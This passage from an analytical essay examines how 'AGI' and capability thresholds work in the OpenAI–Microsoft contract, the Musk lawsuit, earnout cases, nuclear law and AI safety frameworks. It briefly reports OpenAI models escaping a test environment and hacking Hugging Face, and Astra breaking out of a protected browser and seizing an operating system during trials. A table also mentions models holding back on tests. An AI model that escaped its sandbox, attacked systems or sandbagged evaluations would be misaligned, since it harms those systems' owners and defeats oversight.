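OpenAI's leaders did not closely follow the contract in their public statements over those years. In January 2025, with the clause in force, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. Two weeks later he denied rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved it, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. That August he dismissed the term again in an interview, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI ... is 'not a super useful term'* (2025). Later, while the clause still applied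 in a revised form, he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In July 2026, after the clause had gone, he said only that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

The clause did not stop Altman from hinting that AGI had arrived, and he did not announce its arrival at the next opportunity after the clause was removed. He had also been dismissing the term "AGI" long before September, so he probably did not invent the dismissal to play down Brockman's claim. OpenAI's statements match its legal position much less closely than Sperry Rand's did. Sperry Rand gave an early date for ENIAC when it faced Bell and a late one when it faced IBM.

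OpenAI may have had more than one reason not to declare AGI while the clause was in force. It depended on Microsoft for computing power. Altman recalled in the July interview that when OpenAI first sought huge amounts of it, almost every supplier said the company was crazy, and Microsoft was the first to say yes. A company in that position would be foolish to use a disputed definition to cut its supplier's rights. This explanation weakens as OpenAI finds other suppliers, such as Oracle. Another possible reason is that, from late 2025, an expert panel would have had to verify a declaration, so OpenAI could no longer count on its own word to change Microsoft's rights.

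A lawsuit gave OpenAI another reason for caution about declaring AGI. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024 and asked the court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. OpenAI could hardly have announced AGI soon afterwards without helping his case. The lawsuit explains less of OpenAI's caution in 2025, because the company could have claimed AGI for a newer model while denying it for GPT-4.

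Declaring AGI too early also puts a company's credibility at risk. The models of early 2025 had obvious weaknesses, and a company that declared AGI then and had to take it back would have found it harder to raise money. This risk falls as models improve, so we would expect a company to make the declaration when it launches an unusually strong model, which is what happened. The risk also explains Brockman's wording, because "the AGI era" attracts almost as much attention as "we have built AGI" and is much harder to refute.

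Sincere belief would lead to the same timing. In spring 2026 Brockman said that text models were "going to go to AGI" and that he could see much better models coming that year, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Someone who expected this would naturally welcome Astra as the model he had predicted. But people find it easier to believe what benefits them, so money could have played a part even if he was sincere.

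Google and Anthropic are a rough comparison. Neither was known to have a contract like OpenAI's with Microsoft, and neither declared AGI in 2025, which makes the clause look less important. The most likely explanation is that nobody at the leading companies thought people would believe a declaration in 2025, that Astra made one believable to more people, and that the end of the clause let Brockman speak loosely without creating a legal problem. The stock offering may have encouraged him, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

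The rule fits Huang better. Nvidia gains from excitement about AI at any time, and Huang had little to lose, so the rule predicts that he would declare AGI often and with little regard to definitions. By Roytburg's count, he made his third declaration in September. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* links his repeated declarations to Nvidia's sales.

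Siegler thinks OpenAI had nothing to lose either, now that AGI is a marketing term, but he expects the declaration to feed the backlash against AI. Announcing an AGI era also invited people to ask whether OpenAI could control what it had built, because weeks earlier, in July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman said in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* that the company had slowed parts of its research as a result of the incident.

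A stock offering would better test whether incentives decide what OpenAI says about AGI. American law can make a company pay investors for false statements in the documents it uses to sell shares, while its president's remarks about an "era" at a press briefing carry much less legal risk. If incentives do decide, OpenAI's prospectus should avoid saying outright that it has built AGI, however often its executives hint at it elsewhere. An outright claim there would be better evidence of sincere belief than anything Brockman said in September.

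### What a motive proves

Marcus's question about Huang's incentive was a good one, but the answer cannot settle whether AGI has arrived. A motive affects how much a statement is worth as evidence. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is AGI, and that a chip seller would call it AGI 90% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it were not. After the seller's announcement, the chance is

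0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

Suppose the chance that AGI has arrived is 50%. If a disinterested tester would announce AGI 90% of the time when it was present and only 10% of the time when it was absent, the tester's announcement would raise that chance to 90%. The seller's motive makes the seller's announcement nearly worthless as evidence, but the announcement would lower the chance below 50% only if the seller were more likely to announce AGI when it was absent than when it was present.

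Huang's inconsistent statements are a better reason to discount his word than his job is. In March he said that "we've achieved" AGI, but he later said that it arrived with Astra. At least one of these statements was wrong unless he changed his definition in between, and he did not say that he had.

The same skepticism applies to people who deny that AGI has arrived. Marcus has a bet and a reputation to protect, and ARC Prize has a harder benchmark to launch. These interests don't make them wrong, since Crouch also had a conflict of interest and was probably right about Whitehead.

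Some people who think AGI has arrived, such as Cowen, don't sell chips or models. An essay in *Nature* made a similar claim before Astra existed. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argued that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on who wrote the essay.

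Checking a claim like Brockman's requires a definition and access to the model. Marcus's complaint about early access therefore matters more than his question about money. OpenAI could have given him and Brundage the model before the launch and let them test it on the ten tasks from their bet. Reporters at the briefing could then have weighed the results alongside Brockman's opinion.

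## Contracts that depend on AGI arriving

Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract. That would have been false a year earlier. Under agreements dating from 2019, Microsoft would have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The two companies changed how they would decide whether AGI had arrived, and in April 2026 they replaced that condition with fixed dates.

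### How the clause changed

| Terms | Who could declare AGI | Who could object | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft, probably only by suing | Microsoft would lose access to later models |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, once its systems could earn about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft, by disputing the profit estimate | Microsoft would lose access to later models |
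| October 2025 | OpenAI | An independent panel, which had to verify the declaration | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
| February 2026 | No change | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Anyone, without legal effect | Nobody would need to | Nothing |

In 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit that needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Microsoft invested $1 billion and received a commercial licence in return. In its announcement that July, OpenAI offered to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The limit let OpenAI sell technology it developed before AGI without selling AGI itself.

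The 36-page contract stayed private until it became an exhibit at a trial in 2026. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract repeated the definition in OpenAI's Charter almost word for word, but changed "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". The singular could have mattered because the contract seems to require one system that does most valuable work, while a company might satisfy the Charter with two models together, such as one that writes software and another that proves theorems.

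According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI prematurely. GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents found that Microsoft could veto OpenAI's mergers and changes to its structure. But Microsoft had no seat on the board that could declare AGI, and that board dismissed Altman in November 2023 without consulting it. Microsoft could have gone to court over a declaration it thought dishonest, because judges often require a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith. It would then have had to argue about what "most economically valuable work" means.

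A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold. Willison quotes an account from The Information, a technology news site that saw documents OpenAI had given investors. AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. "Ability" has the same weakness as "capable" on the Smithsonian's label for Langley's Aerodrome, because OpenAI would have needed to show only that its systems could earn the money, not that they had. OpenAI's revenue, before any costs, was just over $20 billion in 2025, so a test of profits already earned would have put AGI many years away. With a test of potential profits, a persuasive forecast could have set the date.

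The amount makes more sense as protection for Microsoft than as a measure of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its investments. With a threshold of about $100 billion, Microsoft could expect to recover its money before it lost its rights. But profit also depends on price and the number of subscribers, so an unremarkable model might pass the test if it had a billion paying subscribers, and OpenAI would fail it with a brilliant model sold at cost.

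The threshold might also have moved. According to California Insider, Microsoft's target was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. Four 20% increases would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion, before inflation. It is not publicly known whether the AGI standard rose with the target. If it did, AGI would have become harder to reach each year without any change in what people meant by intelligence.

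### The expert panel

The October 2025 terms, which OpenAI (2025) summarised in a public announcement, still let only OpenAI declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. They also made less depend on the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would end only when the panel verified AGI.

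The announcement describes the trigger in three ways. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until" AGI, and the revenue share lasted until the panel verified AGI. Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology applied before AGI was "declared". If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had agreed in December, the limits on Microsoft would apparently have ended in March and the payments in December. Exclusivity could have ended in either month, or earlier, when the system first met the definition. The full contract may have been clearer than the announcement.

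The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could not offer a shared definition when they discussed the deal on a podcast. A panel without published criteria is much less useful than the committee that defined fusion ignition in 1997, because nobody can prepare for its test or check its decision.

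In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their partnership had not changed, on the same day that OpenAI announced new investment from Amazon. OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" but did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell from the statement whether it was the Charter's wording, the profit standard or something else.

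Two months later, the companies removed the uncertainty. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032 but immediately lose its exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer had any effect. Brockman's answer in September supports that conclusion.

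The new terms freed OpenAI from Microsoft's exclusive rights, which it could otherwise have ended early only by persuading a panel that it had built AGI. They also removed the risk that Microsoft would lose its payments if a panel found that OpenAI had done so.

### What a year was worth

Suppose that OpenAI earns $30 billion a year and pays Microsoft 20% of it. The revenue figure is invented, although *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the April terms, gives 20% as the real share. The payment is then

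0.20 × $30 billion = $6 billion a year

Moving the date of AGI by a year changes the total payments by $6 billion, or $500 million for each month. The table compares three ways of ending the payments if OpenAI declares AGI at the start of 2028 and a panel takes a year to agree. It counts payments from the start of 2027 and ignores any cap.

| What ends the payments | When they end | Total paid | Effect of declaring AGI a year earlier |
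|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's declaration | Start of 2028 | $6 billion | OpenAI saves $6 billion |
| The panel's verification | Start of 2029 | $12 billion | OpenAI saves $6 billion, if the panel still takes a year |
| A fixed date | End of 2030 | $24 billion | None |

The totals don't show that a fixed date is worse for OpenAI, because the companies could agree on a lower percentage or a cap to offset the longer period. The last column is more important. With these figures, raising the chance of a one-year delay by ten percentage points would be worth $600 million to Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore justify spending heavily on lawyers and expert witnesses, and OpenAI would have just as much reason to pay for its own.

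Letting one party declare AGI is quick and sets a clear date that everyone can see. But the declaring party can then stop paying, so its declaration is weak evidence that AGI has arrived, and in practice the other party has to sue to protect itself.

A panel is a good check on a premature declaration, but it doesn't help if OpenAI never makes one, because under the October 2025 terms the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That gap was not serious for the payments, since OpenAI gained from ending them, but it would be in a contract where the developer owed money on reaching AGI. The developer could avoid paying by keeping its best model inside the company and not declaring AGI.

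Panels also take time, and someone has to bear the cost of the wait. If an AGI panel backdated the arrival by twelve months, using the NBER committee's practice of dating recessions retrospectively, OpenAI could ask for $6 billion back in this example. The October terms avoided this by ending the payments on verification, whatever date the panel thought AGI had arrived. The date the payments ended would be easy to prove, but it would depend partly on how fast the panel worked.

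A fixed date leaves almost nothing to argue about, but it does not depend on the event that the clause was written for. Microsoft's licence will run through 2032 whether OpenAI builds a system that does most paid work in 2027 or never builds one.

Dropping the AGI test gave up little by April 2026, because the October 2025 terms had already given Microsoft the right to use models built after AGI. It would have been a large sacrifice in 2019, when the clause was supposed to keep AGI out of commercial hands. The remaining terms that depended on the threshold mostly concerned money and exclusivity, and companies can negotiate those without agreeing on what intelligence is. The companies were right to drop the test, although people who cared about its original purpose had good reason to object to the October 2025 terms.

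### Amazon's hidden milestone

Amazon's investment in OpenAI, announced in February 2026, may include another AGI term. Two days before the announcement, The Information reported that $35 billion of a planned $50 billion might depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public. The companies were still negotiating, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

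Amazon's regulatory filings confirm half of this. GeekWire found that Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion by the end of March and may buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time. A notice that OpenAI has filed for a stock offering can force Amazon to buy them. So can a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days to pay, but the filing's definition of that event is blacked out. Amazon's obligation expires at the end of 2028 if neither event has happened.

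Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden milestone in Amazon's deal is not AGI. GeekWire may be right, but Altman's words don't quite rule out an AGI milestone. Microsoft's old rights would have ended at AGI, whereas an AGI milestone in Amazon's deal would trigger a payment. Altman's statement would be true even if Amazon had promised to pay $35 billion on the day a panel verified AGI.

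The five-day deadline is some evidence for his view. A buyer that must find $35 billion within a week will want no dispute about whether the event has happened, and a revenue target or a signed contract would meet that need better than AGI. A filing for a stock offering certainly does, because it has a date and the companies don't have to agree on what counts as intelligence. OpenAI was preparing an offering by September 2026, so Amazon may have to pay because of the offering before anyone outside the companies learns what the other milestone was.

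### The trial that left AGI undefined

When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, it was about whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity by becoming a profit-making business. The lawsuit's claim about GPT-4 had earlier made it look like the best chance for a court to decide what AGI means. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged having no contract that set terms for his gifts and said he had relied on his understanding of OpenAI's mission and on its corporate charter. The court therefore had no AGI clause between him and OpenAI to interpret.

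Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail on the dangers of AGI, according to The Information. AGI still came up constantly, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that it benefits humanity.

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

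Courts often avoid a hard question when an easier one settles the case. A judge applying the old Microsoft clause might have looked for a missed deadline or a faulty notice before considering whether AGI had arrived.

The lawsuit did show how loosely a company can describe AGI when the exact meaning isn't in dispute. In an April 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) called it "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". Unlike the definition in OpenAI's Charter, this leaves out autonomy, economic value and the word "most", and read literally it would cover a chess computer. The phrase comes from an introductory statement, so a court would probably not treat it as a definition. Still, Sperry Rand lost a patent partly because a judge held it to a broad description of its own invention, so OpenAI would have been wise to use the Charter's wording.

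### Paying on a measurement

Other industries have long written contracts about events that nobody can date in advance. Insurers and governments sell catastrophe bonds to share the cost of disasters. Investors put money into a separate account, where it earns interest, and get it back after a few years unless a specified disaster happens. Some bonds pay out according to the damage, which can take years to total. Others pay out when a physical measurement reaches a set level, such as a wind speed of at least 120 miles an hour at a named weather station. These bonds can pay within weeks because nobody has to assess the damage first.

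But the measurement can miss the harm, a problem insurers call basis risk. Hurricane Beryl damaged thousands of buildings in Jamaica in July 2024, but the country's $150 million bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure had not fallen far enough to trigger it. Hurricane Melissa, a much stronger storm, triggered the full payout in 2025. A contract that paid when an AI system reached a set benchmark score would carry the same risk, since a system can reach the score without being able to do the work the parties cared about.

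Drug companies more often rely on a certifier. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, Celgene's shareholders received one right per share, which would pay $9 if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three drugs by set deadlines. The FDA approved all three, but it approved one of them, a cancer treatment called liso-cel, on 5 February 2021, 36 days after its deadline of 31 December 2020. The rights became worthless, which cost their holders about $6.4 billion.

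The trigger was precise, so nobody could dispute whether or when approval happened. The holders' representative instead sued Bristol Myers Squibb over the timing, accusing it of not working hard enough to meet the deadline.

### The surgical robots

The same thing happened on a larger scale after Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a surgical robot maker, in February 2019. It paid $3.4 billion in cash and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots met ten milestones. *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong.

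The contract required 510(k) clearance from the FDA for a robot called iPlatform. A manufacturer gets this clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After the sale, the FDA decided that iPlatform needed De Novo review, a usually slower route for devices with no such equivalent. The choice of route would matter little to surgeons and patients, but it meant Johnson & Johnson could no longer meet the first milestone as written. The company argued that the later milestones therefore no longer applied.

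Johnson & Johnson had also promised to work as hard towards the milestones as it normally did for its own priority devices. Within weeks of the purchase, however, it made iPlatform compete with Verb, one of its existing robots, and the losing project was expected to be cancelled. iPlatform won, but Johnson & Johnson merged the two projects and used iPlatform largely for parts. It met none of the ten milestones on time, and the former owners of Auris received none of the $2.35 billion.

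In 2024 the trial court awarded them more than $1 billion. It reasoned that good faith required Johnson & Johnson to pursue De Novo approval because it was close enough to 510(k) clearance. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). The parties had repeatedly written "510(k)", and the FDA had been publicly signalling that its policy was changing. Although judges may fill a gap that nobody could have foreseen, they may not add a protection that "easily could have been drafted".

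Even so, the sellers kept most of the award. If the FDA had approved iPlatform for one use through the De Novo route, Johnson & Johnson could then have sought 510(k) clearance for further uses by citing the approved robot as the earlier equivalent device. The later milestones were therefore still achievable, and the court upheld the finding that the company missed them because it broke its promise of effort. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers.

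An AGI contract could easily run into the first problem. Suppose a company promised a payment when its model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would have passed with one harness and failed with another, so a contract that did not name the harness would make a lawsuit likely. If the contract named a harness that ARC Prize later stopped using, a Delaware court would probably refuse to substitute a similar one. The parties could protect themselves by naming a successor test or someone with the power to choose one. The second problem is harder to solve by drafting, because a court needs a standard for judging a promise of effort. In the Auris case, the courts used Johnson & Johnson's treatment of another of its robots. A company trying to build AGI for the first time may have no comparable project.

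### From first to invent to first to file

The United States made a similar trade between precision and fairness for all inventors at once. Under the patent law that applied to ENIAC, two people who claimed the same invention could dispute who had invented it first. They had to prove when each had formed the complete idea and made it work, and whether the one who thought of it first had kept at it without long breaks. The evidence included laboratory notebooks, letters and old memories. The America Invents Act of 2011 replaced this inquiry for applications with filing dates from 16 March 2013. Priority now generally goes to the inventor who files first, which the Patent Office can determine from its own records.

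The change would have simplified one part of ENIAC's history. Eckert and Mauchly and their rival at Bell Telephone Laboratories would have compared filing dates, and Sperry Rand would have had less reason to keep changing the date of its machine. Public use would have remained an issue, because the law still allows inventors only a one-year grace period.

Critics of the reform argued that it favours large companies, which can pay lawyers to file quickly, over lone inventors who had the idea first. But an applicant must still be an inventor, not a copyist, and an inventor who publishes first has a year to file. The Patent Office can also hear a complaint that one applicant took the invention from another. Only applicants can bring such a complaint, so Atanasoff, who never filed, could not have brought one against Mauchly.

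The new rule is easier to apply because it goes by filing date, which shows who reached the Patent Office first. A historian who wants to know who had the idea still needs the notebooks. A comparable rule for AGI would recognise the first developer to submit a system that passed an agreed test. This would give a clear answer for a prize or a contract, but it would pass over a company that had built such a system a year earlier and kept it secret, as the British government did with Colossus.

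## Laws and safety rules set off by a threshold

OpenAI and Microsoft could drop AGI from their contract because only the two of them had to agree. Laws and safety rules also use thresholds to decide when a government must cut off aid or when a company must guard a model more closely. Dating one of these thresholds wrongly can harm people who had no say in its wording. Governments have used such rules longest for nuclear weapons.

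### Five nuclear powers, by treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Under Article IX, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The deadline had passed before anyone signed, so no country could gain that status by building a bomb. As War on the Rocks points out, this leaves India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea with nuclear weapons but without the legal status of nuclear-weapon states.

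India exploded a device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The word would have made no difference under Article IX, which also covers any "other nuclear explosive device", and India had not signed the treaty anyway. But it let India show that it could build a bomb while denying that it had one. India's arrival as a nuclear power has at least five possible dates:

| What counts | Date |
|---|---|
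| Exploding a device | 1974 |
| Making weapons | Late 1980s |
| Testing weapons openly | May 1998 |
| Having a force it could use | 1999 at the earliest |
| Legal status under the NPT | Never |

The late-1980s date comes from Jo and Gartzke's dataset of nuclear programmes, which treats having weapons and being able to make them as separate stages. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, adds that the 1974 explosion was disappointingly small, and that after the 1998 tests India still needed at least a year's work before it could credibly claim a usable force.

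### What Washington certified about Pakistan

In the 1980s the United States was sending weapons and money through Pakistan to Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army, but it also suspected Pakistan of building a nuclear bomb. In August 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not "possess" a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its possessing one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the first condition factual and the second judgemental, and argues that the amendment favoured continued aid. The word "possess" was convenient, because a country that had made every part of a bomb but not assembled them could be said not to possess one.

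In *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, dated 27 October 1986, Reagan (1986) certified both points in a single sentence and gave no evidence. Reagan (1987), Reagan (1988) and Bush (1989) repeated the sentence in later memorandums.

Officials knew much more than the sentence suggests. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, over secret purchases of nuclear technology. Walters spoke of "incontrovertible intelligence", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. In 1984 Reagan told Zia in a secret letter that the United States would accept uranium enriched to no more than 5%, far below the roughly 90% a bomb normally needs.

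About a week after the 1986 certification, the newspaper article *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* reported that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5% and had tested a conventional explosive device in September as part of its work on a bomb's trigger. One official said that Pakistan could assemble a bomb within two weeks, and another source said the bomb was "two screwdriver turns" away. A senior official who monitored the programme said that the administration would not punish Pakistan even if it found a finished bomb.

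That remark was tested in July 1987, when American agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani trying to buy a special steel for enrichment equipment. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) traces the argument inside the government through declassified records. In August a senior diplomat, Michael Armacost, told Zia that American information showed enrichment above 90%. Zia laughed this off and said the United States "will have to accept my word". In November Kenneth Adelman, head of the government's arms-control agency, urged Reagan to keep up the pressure by delaying the certification, but the secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted it signed. Reagan signed it on 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez.

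The State Department's talking points for Congress that summer explain the reluctance. They warned that a "hasty reaction" might weaken Reagan's position in talks with the Soviet Union about Afghanistan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan*, an aid package worth $4 billion over six years was also at stake, and the administration planned the 1987 certification to open the way for it.

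Reagan treated two other laws differently. The Symington amendment required him to cut off aid over enrichment, and the Solarz amendment over illegal purchases, but both allowed him to waive the penalty. In January 1988 he accepted that Pakistan's activities triggered both laws and waived the penalties because, as the White House (1988) put it, disrupting the relationship would be "counterproductive". He was thus willing to acknowledge violations when he could still continue the aid, but the Pressler Amendment had no waiver. Admitting that Pakistan had a bomb would have ended the aid, and Reagan certified that there was no bomb.

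The certificates may have been literally true, and Reagan told Congress that aid was the best way to dissuade Pakistan from going further. This argument has some merit, because Pakistan continued its programme after the aid stopped and tested weapons in 1998. But years of aid had not kept enrichment below 5% either.

In 1990 George H. W. Bush did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb. Pressler told the Senate in 1995 that Pakistan had still not received 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered (Congressional Record (1995)). The dates only partly support the common criticism that Washington acknowledged the bomb once it no longer needed Pakistan. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, yet Bush certified again that October, and some officials later said that decisive evidence reached them only in July 1990. Most likely the evidence improved just as the United States had less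 reason to overlook it.

### A test, or enough material for a bomb

Hymans asks which sign best shows that a country has become a nuclear power. The traditional answer is its first nuclear test. Since the 1990s many analysts have preferred an earlier sign, the point at which a country has a "significant quantity" of fissile material, roughly enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Their reasoning comes from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued that a government that could assemble a bomb within days or hours in effect has one already. By his standard, Pakistan was a nuclear power by about 1986, well before its first test in 1998.

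Hymans defends using a nuclear test as the threshold because an explosion is public and hard to dispute, and the NPT already uses it. He admits this threshold is imperfect. The United States never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, although it had tested another type three weeks earlier, and Israel has apparently never tested a bomb. But he thinks Israel is a rare exception, and that counting fissile material leads to worse mistakes.

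North Korea is his main example. In November 1993 American intelligence analysts put the chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs at "better than even". By 2002 the CIA had dropped the odds and was telling Congress that the country had one bomb and possibly two. When North Korea tested a device in 2006, the explosion was under one kiloton, the weakest first test in history. In 2008 it handed over about 18,000 pages of records, which reportedly showed that it had taken no plutonium from its reactor before 1992, so the analysts had probably been wrong about the plutonium as well as the bomb.

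Hymans also fears that a lower threshold would tempt governments to claim a status they had not earned. *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (2026) gives a fitting example from February 2010, when Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared his country a "nuclear state" because it could enrich uranium to 20%.

Hymans is persuasive about how to describe a country accurately. But a law meant to stop a country from getting the bomb needs an earlier sign than a test, because by the time of a test the law has failed. Relying on an earlier sign means more mistakes. Hymans himself supports tracking fissile material, so long as nobody confuses having the material with having a bomb.

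### Counting computation

People who write AI rules face much the same choice between measuring what goes into a system and measuring what it can do. Some rules use a third trigger, the word "AGI" itself.

| Trigger | What it measures | How it can miss a danger | How it can fire needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The arithmetic used to train a model | A smaller model becomes dangerous through better training or tools | A large model has no dangerous abilities |
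| Tested capability | Performance on dangerous tasks | The tests are weak, or the model holds back | The model beats a test that is easier than real targets |
| AGI | Whatever the chosen definition covers | A narrower system is dangerous | A broadly able system is harmless |

Computation is the closest equivalent to fissile material. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). The model's developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and also counts later rounds of training. Its heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual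 revenue above $500 million.

Engineers estimate the figure for a typical language model with a simple formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The second model would probably not be much more dangerous, but the developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, whereas testers can't examine a model until it exists.

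The European threshold now covers more than a handful of models. Tech Jack Solutions, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the number above it has more than doubled since the first guidance on complying with the law. Huang said Astra was trained on 100,000 chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible round number, the training run would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours and California's in under 12 days.

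In November 2025, just after the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act, the lobby group CCIA complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). CCIA's members include Amazon, Apple and Google. The amendments took effect in July 2026 and postponed many of the Act's duties, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but National Law Review notes that the duties for the largest models kept their original timetable.

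CCIA's members would save money if the line moved, but whether it should move depends on its purpose. If it is supposed to identify the most advanced models of the day, it has to rise as training runs grow. The Act is closer to this view, since it defines the abilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models. If the line is supposed to mark a fixed level of danger, it should probably fall, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The Commission can partly avoid the problem by designating a model below the line, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is harmless.

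Neither law's figure includes the computation a model uses after release, when it reasons about a task. Performance can change a lot at that stage. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, depended heavily on the harness.

### "We cannot rule it out"

Several AI companies have written safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's framework uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

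On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its tests had clearly ruled out the danger in earlier models, but could not do so for Opus 4. Anthropic tightened security to make the model harder to steal and added filters to detect a narrow class of questions about weapons. It kept testing the model and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

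OpenAI went through a similar process with Astra. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions even during training. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating.

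By then the evidence had grown. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have read about those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI was sensible not to wait for more examples, though a strict reader might object that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems.

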